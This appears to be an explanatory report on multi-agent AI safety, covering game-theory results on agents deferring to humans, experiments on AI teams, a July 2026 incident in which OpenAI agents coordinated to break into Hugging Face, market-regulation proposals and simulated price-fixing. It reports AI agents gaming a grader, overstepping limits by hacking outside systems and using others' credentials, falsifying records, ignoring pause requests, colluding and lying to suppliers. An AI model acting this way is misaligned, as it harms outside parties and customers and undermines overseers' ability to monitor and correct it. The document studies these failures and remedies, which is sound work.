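Whether the agents wait depends on how the values of their actions combine. Agrawal and colleagues proved that if the value of both acting is the sum of what each action is worth alone, agents that would wait on their own still wait in a group. This is because the other agent's action adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it doesn't change which option is best. The result holds for any number of agents and doesn't require their beliefs to follow a bell curve.

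When the values of the agents' actions don't simply add up, each agent's decision depends on its marginal contribution, which is the value of both acting minus the value of the other acting alone. If the other agent is going to act, the first waits only if its belief about this contribution meets the single-agent condition. The agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 waits when the limit is 0.5, but if acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution is 0.55 and it stops waiting.

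The paper's main example is a company with two advertising campaigns, each run by an AI agent. A marketing manager can stop either campaign. If both run, 40% of the budget goes to the first and 60% to the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with s and b both equal to 1. When the other campaign is off, waiting is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48, so each agent waits. When both agents are in play, the only equilibrium in which neither chooses at random is for both to launch without asking, even though both expect a better result if both wait. Each launches because, if it waited, the manager might run only the other campaign.

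Because the campaigns share a budget, the first agent's expected contribution falls only from 0.48 to 0.384, while the variance of its belief falls from 1 to 0.32. That lowers the limit for waiting from 0.5 to 0.16. The expected contribution was just below the limit and is now above it, so the agent is confident enough to act without asking.

Assurance that the other agent will wait isn't enough in this case, because the first agent would still expect 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting. A more reliable manager would help. With b = 1, the manager approves a campaign worth 1 about 73% of the time. If that rose to 92% (b = 0.4), each agent would wait even if it expected the other to launch. A manager who never made mistakes would remove the problem, because they could always choose the best option still available.

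The company can make such changes itself, or put both campaigns under one agent. Better human judgement would help the two countries less, because a country that waits lets its rival get ahead.

Agrawal and colleagues call the result for simple sums "knife-edge" because even small departures can break it. The term fits the general guarantee but overstates the fragility for most agents. The bonus of 0.15 leads an agent to stop waiting only if it already expected its action to be worth between 0.35 and 0.5. An agent that expected 0.1 would still wait. Agrawal and colleagues also report failures with several other ways of combining values, but leave the details to a longer version of the paper.

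Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had already studied simpler cases with two agents. They mapped which beliefs about the payoffs and human reliability lead both agents to ask for supervision. When the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, in some cases one of them asked more often as the human became less reliable, the opposite of what we would expect from the single-agent threshold.

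These models are far simpler than real deployments. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, the agents choose at the same time, can't communicate and never update their beliefs. Communication might let them agree to wait, or let one mislead the other. Except for simple sums, it is unclear whether the problem gets worse with more than two agents. The paper includes no experiment, and a language model may not choose by comparing expected payoffs.

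### Experiments with groups of language models

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether language models behave worse in teams. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main tests used its model Claude Opus 4.1. They gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to advise a client on problems like those behind real US enforcement cases, and the other two involved writing software. The researchers scored the work on how well it met the business goal and, for the consultancy tasks, on how well it followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

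One client, a bank, wanted more profit from its loans and had noticed how much it earned from poorer borrowers who kept extending their debts. The single agent refused to target these people and suggested fairer products. Its proposal scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. The team recommended finding areas where households earned less than $45,000, designing loans to keep borrowers refinancing, and preparing paperwork to defend the plan to regulators. Its proposal scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

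Across the consultancy tasks, the teams scored 2.92 points lower on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a high ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. An AI model did this scoring, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The AI grader's averages were 0.42 and 0.85, so people also found a gap, but a somewhat smaller one.

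The transcripts suggest two explanations. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to ignore the ethics of the whole plan. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but other agents ignored their messages and left them out of later emails. In one software run, an agent wrote code that would recommend as much misinformation as possible. A second agent approved that code, even though it had written a more balanced version itself.

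These failures can occur without the strategic pressure of the off-switch game. The agents shared a goal and had nothing to gain by acting first. Penalties and assurances between rivals would therefore not address the problem, which comes from how the team divides its work.

Better models may close much of the ethics gap between teams and single agents. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also nearly vanished in a task about treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, where the score depended on how many cases the software missed. In the news recommendation task, the gap stayed at about 0.14, although both teams and single agents recommended less misinformation than before. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini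 often failed to send its emails in the right format. These results support testing teams separately, but they don't show that teams always behave worse.

Other experiments find group effects in models from several companies. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), six models judged moral dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies. After discussion, the models were more willing to accept directly harming one person to benefit others, such as pushing someone to their death to save five. The odds of a more accepting rating rose by about 80%. Their judgements didn't change significantly when the harm was less direct, as when someone flips a switch. A utilitarian might not call this worse behaviour, but testing one copy wouldn't predict the group's answer. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of hazardous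 tasks when working alone and 61.2% when taking instructions from a more permissive model.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), from the Cooperative AI Foundation, where Hammond also works, argues from such findings and from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that many safety properties fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. The evidence suggests that this happens often, but there are exceptions, such as the agents whose payoffs simply add up and the Opus 4.5 teams that behaved almost as well as single agents.

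*Aligning AI Teams* (2026), a follow-up to the work by Shen and colleagues, provides the most useful evidence on remedies. It attributes much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each agent leaves the whole project's safety to the others. Shen and colleagues had found that adding reviewers didn't close the gap. In the follow-up, the most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety for the whole system and have a coordinating agent write down the safety requirements. A company can do this within its own team without retraining the model, but two rival countries would first have to agree on whose safety lead both systems should obey.

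## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In the experiments on AI teams, researchers decided which agents would work together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart formed a group on their own during a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

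The other main account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they could study, and they had only six days at the company.

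### What happened

On July 7, OpenAI restarted a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI model can attack software. Each agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some of them for several days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

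Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on July 8 one of them left a message asking for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the same place as a message board. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

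The group became fairly well organised. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. The agents agreed on ways to reserve shared tools and to object to one another's plans. But they also ignored requests to pause and overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally impersonated another.

About 700 of the agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face on July 11. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Many of the agents stopped running early the next morning, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI didn't detect the activity until July 19, after agents had spent several more days attacking OpenAI's own research systems.

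### What the agents wanted

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents found a way to work out the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag. They wanted to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it, and thought Hugging Face might have useful information. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this was a stronger motive for the attack than stealing the answers.

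The researchers used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Most agents gave several reasons, and the researchers didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation without having these results, thought the group's goal was to get the answers.

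The agents broke into another company's systems only to pass a test, and they were wrong about the grader. It checked only the flag, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that the attack did not improve their scores.

### Causes in the individual models

The agents had learned to cheat during training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents tried to probe systems beyond their task more often as training progressed, in a run that contributed to the research model.

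The remedy is to detect cheating during training and stop rewarding it. Doing this perfectly would have prevented the attack, because agents that weren't trying to cheat would have had little reason to look for the board or attack anyone. But OpenAI says that all current frontier models cheat in this way to some extent, and a partial improvement helps less when there are so many agents. If training had made agents a hundred times less likely to join in, there might still have been seven attackers instead of 700, and it took only one agent to start the board.

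Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. These 198 made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI could have removed the tasks it knew to be impossible, and let agents stop after reporting that a task couldn't be done. This would have taken little effort, and might well have prevented this particular attack.

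It wouldn't have removed the underlying problem, though. The first message board appeared in May, during training, when an agent couldn't reach a file it needed and left a note asking other agents for it. An agent that responds badly to an impossible task will eventually be given another one, because it is difficult, according to OpenAI, to make sure that every task in a large training run can be solved as intended.

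OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests about hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. After the incident, it compared the research setup with the instructions and software used in its public products. In preliminary experiments, the products' setup could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

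This is encouraging for people who use those products, but it doesn't solve the problem for tests. A developer needs to know what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards, which requires testing it with at least some of them off. During such a test, safety depends more on containing and monitoring the model.

OpenAI wasn't monitoring its research tests closely enough. It already used AI systems to check the written reasoning of some of its models, but mostly for internal coding work. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and rarely discussed hiding it from people. However, Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the records they examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record, apparently to test ways of fooling the grader.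 OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

An alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already missed several chances. One of its teams noticed the first message board in late May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using the board during an earlier run of ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. In early July, the agents overloaded the service they were using, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board. The people in charge of the response didn't realise how important it was, and the tests soon resumed.

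Better monitoring alone might therefore have produced one more alert that nobody acted on. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This is a network-level measure because it changes what people in the company must do when an AI system behaves badly. If OpenAI had followed such a rule on June 27, it would probably have investigated the board two weeks before the attack.

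### Causes in the group

The board let the agents do things none of them could have done alone. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the results. Agents running out of time passed on their notes. Wijk and colleagues think that even a similarly capable agent with much more time probably couldn't have achieved some of what the group did.

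Isolating the agents properly would probably have prevented an attack on this scale. The agent that found the first way into Hugging Face's servers had started looking for access because of a request on the board, and hundreds of others then built on its discovery. But isolation wouldn't have made the agents behave well individually. In May, an agent looking for a missing file had tried to get it using somebody else's Hugging Face credentials.

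OpenAI had always intended to isolate the agents, but after it erased the first board, agents created another within about two days of the tests restarting. A company that relies on isolation has to get it right every time, because thousands of capable agents are looking for a gap.

The agents also followed each other's example. One recognised that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in. Many expressed doubts about whether this was ethical or allowed, but Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts rarely made much difference. They describe one agent that refused to take part.

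In one case, an agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The same readiness to follow peers could spread caution if enough of the group were cautious.

No agent reported the attack to a person. A search of the records found only three to six agents that considered reporting what others were doing. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Developers could give agents a simple way to contact a person and train them to use it. A report on July 8 would have given OpenAI more than two days to act, though OpenAI would have needed to take it more seriously than its own earlier alerts.

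It is hard to tell how much the agents influenced each other's decisions. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that found it may have been easy to persuade, or may have used their peers as an excuse for something they would have done anyway. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same model on the same tasks with and without messages from other agents, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't because they had no access to the research model.

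### Training agents to cooperate

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams, in which one agent can divide a task among subagents and exchange messages with them. It believes this training led agents to look for ways to cooperate even when they were supposed to work alone. During one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, became much more common.

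The same training may have taught agents to defer to each other. On the board, a reluctant agent agreed to an experiment that would probably make it fail its task, after others urged it to keep its promise. Another recognised that it shouldn't harm outside systems and paused, but a peer told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. One researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that agents trained to collaborate may have treated such messages as instructions. The investigators couldn't test this because their remit excluded questions about training.

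OpenAI plans to train agents to resist harmful messages from sources they can't verify. It would train models individually, even though the problem appears only when agents interact. This training could have prevented many agents from joining the attack, but probably not the ones that decided for themselves that it would be useful.

Making agents suspicious of all their peers would create other problems, since agents that trusted each other less would probably be even worse at combining what they know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options. Each agent had some information that the others lacked, and the group needed to combine it to choose correctly. Groups running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time. Groups running other Claude models succeeded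 only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the information nearly always chose correctly.

Another of Anthropic's experiments gave agents conflicting goals. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. All the models tested assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work. In most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked out the others or the agents never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out.

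Agents' tendency to cooperate is therefore useful when their instructions conflict but dangerous when they share a bad idea, so training can't simply increase or reduce it. Anderson notes that Anthropic's training of models to resist hostile agents seems to have contributed to lying and price-fixing in a simulated business.

### When copies fail together

Most of the attackers were copies of one model. Copies tend to respond to a situation in the same way, so a weakness in one is likely to appear in many others at once, which is called correlated failure. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on a programming project, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all tried to get ahead by sending requests rapidly. In one run they submitted 2.4 million jobs, and the system accepted 117.

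Anderson argues that developers underestimate this danger because they worry mainly about a model that secretly pursues the same harmful goal everywhere. The agents in ExploitGym didn't need such a goal, because they shared a tendency to cheat and met the same kind of impossible task. He warns that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) would fail if it relied only on evidence that the model has no lasting hidden goals.

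Using a greater variety of models might limit how far a failure spreads, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined the board and helped with the attack. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced in August 2026 that it had found related behaviour in Mythos 5, a different company's model. Copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate between separate test runs, and had used accounts created by other agents. He considers this less serious than the Hugging Face case, but it makes it harder to blame such behaviour entirely on one company's training.

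Variety is more clearly useful in monitoring. Anderson recommends that the monitor be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family. The investigation of the attack shows why. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They found that it often accepted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

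The attack is best described as a failure of one model, made much more harmful by communication among its copies. Single-agent risk includes copies acting as one, and 95% of these agents were copies of a single model with a common aim. The harm was not structural by Shah and colleagues' test, since better training of that model would probably have prevented it. The agents were also misbehaving before they met, unlike those in the off-switch game, which are safe on their own.

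### How much a group adds

Anderson argues that groups make such failures worse and that developers barely test for this. In the system cards that companies publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks, he found only two examples of tests with several agents: a set of basic tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition. Testing one agent at a time might reveal that it cheats, but wouldn't show how far the behaviour would spread or what hundreds of agents could do together.

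An experiment by Anthropic offers some evidence to the contrary. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. For comparison, it assigned separate agents to different parts of the code. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces), and the separate agents found 21 while generating 6.5 million.

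The group found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the separate agents found about three. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because roughly half of the group's discoveries were in parts of the projects that the separate agents hadn't been told to search. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on the core code that both searched. On that basis, coordination gave little advantage for the same amount of computing.

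The result is less reassuring than it first appears because only 12 of the flaws turned up in both searches, so the group was finding different flaws from the separate agents. The group's agents also chose where to look, built their own tools and began to specialise. Anthropic expects coordinated groups to do better than separate agents in future.

Searching for flaws is also easy to divide into independent pieces. Anderson points out that a real attack often depends on combining discoveries, and that a large group can do more before the defenders respond. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent's discovery reached hundreds of others within hours. The experiment suggests that a group may not have much advantage when agents can work separately, but it provides little evidence about attacks in which each step depends on the last.

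Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with a difficult goal has more reason to recruit others. The July attack supports this only weakly, because although agents looked for help when they got stuck, the group kept trying to pass the same test.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI isolated the files containing the research model and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. It is also restricting internet access from its research systems and aims to monitor the reasoning of every model that can use tools.

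Its technical report lists 34 specific measures, of which only two mention interaction between agents. One is the plan to expand training and evaluation with several agents. The other is a framework that will define when staff must respond to warning signs, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Most of the remaining measures concern security, the behaviour of individual models, or decisions by staff.

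Counting the measures this way understates what OpenAI is doing about the group problem. Stricter isolation should make it harder for agents to set up another message board, and monitoring each agent's reasoning could reveal that it is talking to others. The attack also began with a model that had learned to cheat, so it is reasonable to put much of the effort into that problem. The plan is weakest on testing. Apart from the one item on training and evaluation, it includes little about how OpenAI will find out what large groups of its agents do together.

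METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. It also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, so that they could test whether training agents to work in teams had taught them to follow each other into the attack.

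## A proposal for regulated markets of AI agents

After the July attack, OpenAI concentrated on keeping its agents apart. Many companies will want their agents to work together, because agents that can hire each other get more done. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes letting agents do business with one another, but only in markets whose rules make harm expensive and easy to trace. Most of the measures it proposes are network-level.

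### Why general ability might first appear in a network

Tomašev and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that one developer will build such a system and can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues think general ability could instead emerge from a network of narrower agents that pass work to each other, which they call a patchwork AGI.

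Their example is a financial report. One agent takes the request and divides it up. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents and software to coordinate them. A better way of dividing tasks among them could suddenly make the network more capable, and people might not notice because tests of the individual agents would show nothing new. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

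This is a hypothesis, and part of the case for it has weakened. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, so a single system may reach general intelligence before a network of agents does. But the case for regulating these markets doesn't depend on which of them reaches it first. The software at German petrol stations raised the prices drivers paid, even though it was nowhere near general intelligence.

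### The rules of the market

Tomašev and colleagues arrange their safeguards in four layers: market design, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They expect every safeguard to fail sometimes, so the layers need to fail for different reasons. That may be hard if the agents and the systems that monitor them all run on a few companies' models, since copies of a model share its weaknesses.

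The market's design begins by insulating it from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. An agent that needed outside information would get it through an approved channel, and a person would check its code, payments and messages before they affected anything outside. Operators would also divide the market into sections, so that an agent that runs code couldn't directly contact one that handles private data.

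Each agent would have a cryptographic identifier, which works like a signature that others can check but can't forge. A central directory would link the identifier to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner, and the same would apply to any agent that another agent created. If an agent cheated, the operator could cancel its credentials, freeze its assets and find out who was responsible. Without such a link, an owner could replace a banned agent with an identical one under a new name.

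Before accepting a high-stakes task, an agent would have to place a deposit with a third party. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. The deterrent effect depends on the chance of getting caught. If the overseer catches one case in five, a $10,000 deposit creates an expected loss of $2,000, which deters only harmful acts worth less than that. Deterring a $5,000 fraud would take either a $25,000 deposit or, with the deposit still at $10,000, an overseer that catches half of all cases. Large deposits would shut out small firms, so the quality of the overseer matters a lot.

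Deposits also work only if somebody cares about losing the money. The agents in the July attack were trying to pass a test, so the threat of losing a deposit might not have stopped them, but it would have given OpenAI another reason to act on the first alert.

Circuit breakers, like those stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices move too fast, would slow or stop agents automatically. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions, one group taking over most of the computing power, and agents creating new tools unusually quickly. The market would first raise charges or limit the fastest agents. In an emergency, it would pause everything non-essential until overseers understood the problem. A circuit breaker would have stopped OpenAI's test at the June alert, and staff would have had to justify restarting it.

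Some harm comes from actions that cost an agent almost nothing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny charge on each interaction, like proposed taxes on financial transactions. In one run of Anthropic's experiment, agents submitted 2.4 million jobs to a system with limited capacity, which accepted 117. A charge of a tenth of a cent per submission would have totaled $2,400, or about $20 for each accepted job. At that rate, an agent that needed 20 messages to negotiate a purchase would pay two cents. The operator should probably exempt safety warnings, since a charge would discourage those too.

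### A fee for cluttering a shared database

Tomašev and colleagues work out one charge in more detail, for a shared database that many agents search and add to. An agent that fills the database with near-copies of existing entries makes every search slower and less accurate, which mostly harms the other agents. Economists call a charge that matches the harm to others a Pigouvian tax. Here, software would compare each new entry with the verified ones already in the database and charge more for greater overlap.

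The amounts below are illustrative. A client pays an agent 2 cents for each entry it adds, and a completely redundant entry costs the database's other users 5 cents in total. The fee is 5 cents multiplied by the share of the entry that is redundant.

| | Near-copy (95% redundant) | Mostly new (10% redundant) |
|---|---|---|
| **Client pays** | 2.00 cents | 2.00 cents |
| **Fee** | 4.75 cents | 0.50 cents |
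| **Agent's profit** | −2.75 cents | 1.50 cents |

Without the fee, an agent that added 10,000 near-copies would earn $200 and cost everyone else $475. With the fee, it would lose $275, so it would have no reason to add them. It could still make money by adding new material.

The operator has to estimate the damage fairly accurately. If it estimated that a redundant entry cost other users only 2 cents, the fee for a near-copy would be 1.9 cents. The agent would still make a tenth of a cent on each one, so it would keep adding them.

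Overlap is also an imperfect measure of harm. A laboratory that confirms another's safety result will write a similar entry, and the fee would discourage this even if the confirmation were very valuable to everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes useful, and say that each kind of problem would need its own way of estimating the value of new information. Agents would also have a reason to write entries that score as new but add nothing, so the operator would have to keep improving the measure.

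### What the market needs from each agent

The proposal still requires work on individual models alongside the market rules. Tomašev and colleagues say every agent must be aligned, resist manipulation by other agents, and be interruptible, meaning that authorised overseers can safely stop it. Agents would have to meet these standards before entering the market and pass further tests as the standards improved.

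Nobody yet knows how to guarantee all of this. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that strict containment of an individual agent may not be fully achievable, and that examining a model's internal workings can't yet replace thorough tests of its behaviour.

The operator would also need to test agents in groups, because testing them one at a time would miss cases like the off-switch game, where agents that are safe alone become unsafe together. Stopping an agent is also harder in a group, because it may have handed parts of its task to other agents, and overseers would have to find and stop those agents as well.

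The market's enforcement depends on trustworthy AI. A simple program can release a payment when a document arrives, but it can't assess the document's quality. Tomašev and colleagues would leave that to an "AI judge" that an independent body would supply and strictly test. Another AI system would help decide whether an agent lost its deposit. A judge that sided with the agents it was reviewing, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in the investigation of the July attack, would let harmful agents keep their deposits.

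### An experiment with enforced penalties

Tomašev and colleagues didn't test their design. *Institutional AI* builds on it, and a companion paper with the same main title reports an experiment on one part of the design, the use of automatic penalties to prevent collusion.

Two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products. In each round, they choose how much of each product to make, and the price falls as total output rises. They can see past prices, output and profits but can't send each other messages. The setup follows an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which one firm could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. In all ten runs of that version, each firm came to dominate the product it could make more cheaply.

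Dividing the market is tempting, as we can calculate from Lin and colleagues' numbers. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the two firms' total output of it. If the firms compete, the cheaper producer of each product makes about 47 units and the other makes about 27. The price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only the product it can produce more cheaply, it makes 60 units, the price rises to 70, and it earns 1,800 a round. Each firm gains about 356 a round, and their customers together lose about 889.

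The newer experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model and pairs of different ones. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three arrangements:

- No rules against collusion.
- A written ban in the instructions given to both firms, with no enforcement.
- A program that monitored output and penalised signs of collusion. It started with a warning, then imposed fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. It could also suspend a firm that persisted. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits to reduce their fines.

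The researchers graded collusion by how much each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with ordinary competition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe collusion** | 50.0% of runs | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% of runs | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Average total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and the average grade for GPT-5 Mini got worse. Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. The researchers explain this with a condition for when collusion stops paying:

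pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability that the firm gets a penalty, S is the expected cost of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. With Lin and colleagues' numbers, Δπ is 356. A fine of 35% of a round's profit is 630, so it deters a firm only if the chance of a fine is above about 56%. A 75% fine needs a chance of 26%, and a 100% fine needs 20%. Fines that rise with repeated offences can therefore work even if the program misses many cases.

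The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the program penalised specialisation and market dominance, the same features the researchers used to grade collusion. The firms may have learned to avoid those features without competing much harder. Total profit fell by 16%, which suggests customers got a better deal, but part of the fall came from the fines. The program issued 427 fines, and only 9 of the 90 runs had no enforcement.

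A written ban is also one of the weakest model-level measures. The experiment shows that penalties worked better than instructions, but not how penalties would compare with training a model not to fix prices.

The experiment also points to a tension in the design by Tomašev and colleagues. The firms knew the kinds of behaviour the program monitored and the penalties, and a penalty can't deter an agent that doesn't know about it. But Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the exact triggers secret and change them over time, because agents that know a limit may stay just below it. A market could do both by publishing the offences and penalties while keeping the detection thresholds secret.

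### Cartels and lies in a simulated vending business

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, gives some idea of what training can achieve. Several AI models run competing vending machines for a simulated year, and can email, trade with and pay each other. Their instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance.

Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had proposed common prices to its rivals, recruited all three into a cartel, according to Claude World, a fan site. It also got a 40% discount from a supplier after falsely saying that it bought from nobody else.

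Opus 4.8, released later in 2026, behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports finding none of the lying or power-seeking that the company had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. In one case, it noted that the rules didn't seem to forbid coordination, agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

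Anthropic appears to have removed some of the training against hostile agents before releasing Opus 4.8. Anderson had linked that training to lying and price-fixing. Its removal would explain why the lies stopped and why the model became easier to cheat. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and agreed to pay about twice as much for its stock.

Opus 4.8 lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Better behaviour may have cost it money, but Andon Labs explained part of the gap differently. At its highest setting, the model reasoned at such length that it often had to condense its memory and may have lost track of its business. It did much better at a lower setting, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

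The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to control a rival's prices by making the rival depend on it for stock. It was the only model to initiate price-fixing in a match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

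In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed to sell drinks in the Arena. Each paid $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Reece (2026), a blogger quoting TechCrunch, recounts that Sol cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. If they bought 90 bottles a day, three machines that kept to the agreement would each sell 30 and make a profit of $19.50. A machine that undercut the others by a cent could sell all 90 and make $57.60.

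Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 invented offers from suppliers and broke truces with competitors.

Sol's dishonesty made the cartel less stable, which was good for customers. A model trained only to keep its promises might have kept prices high for longer. Developers therefore need to train models to refuse price-fixing specifically, as well as to be honest.

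Models in the simulation behaved quite differently under the same instructions, which shows that training matters. But the results also support enforcement. When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it usually seemed to fear punishment, while an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons. A model that avoids collusion because it expects punishment may collude in a market where punishment is unlikely. Penalties would also still apply if a company replaced a well-behaved model with a worse one.

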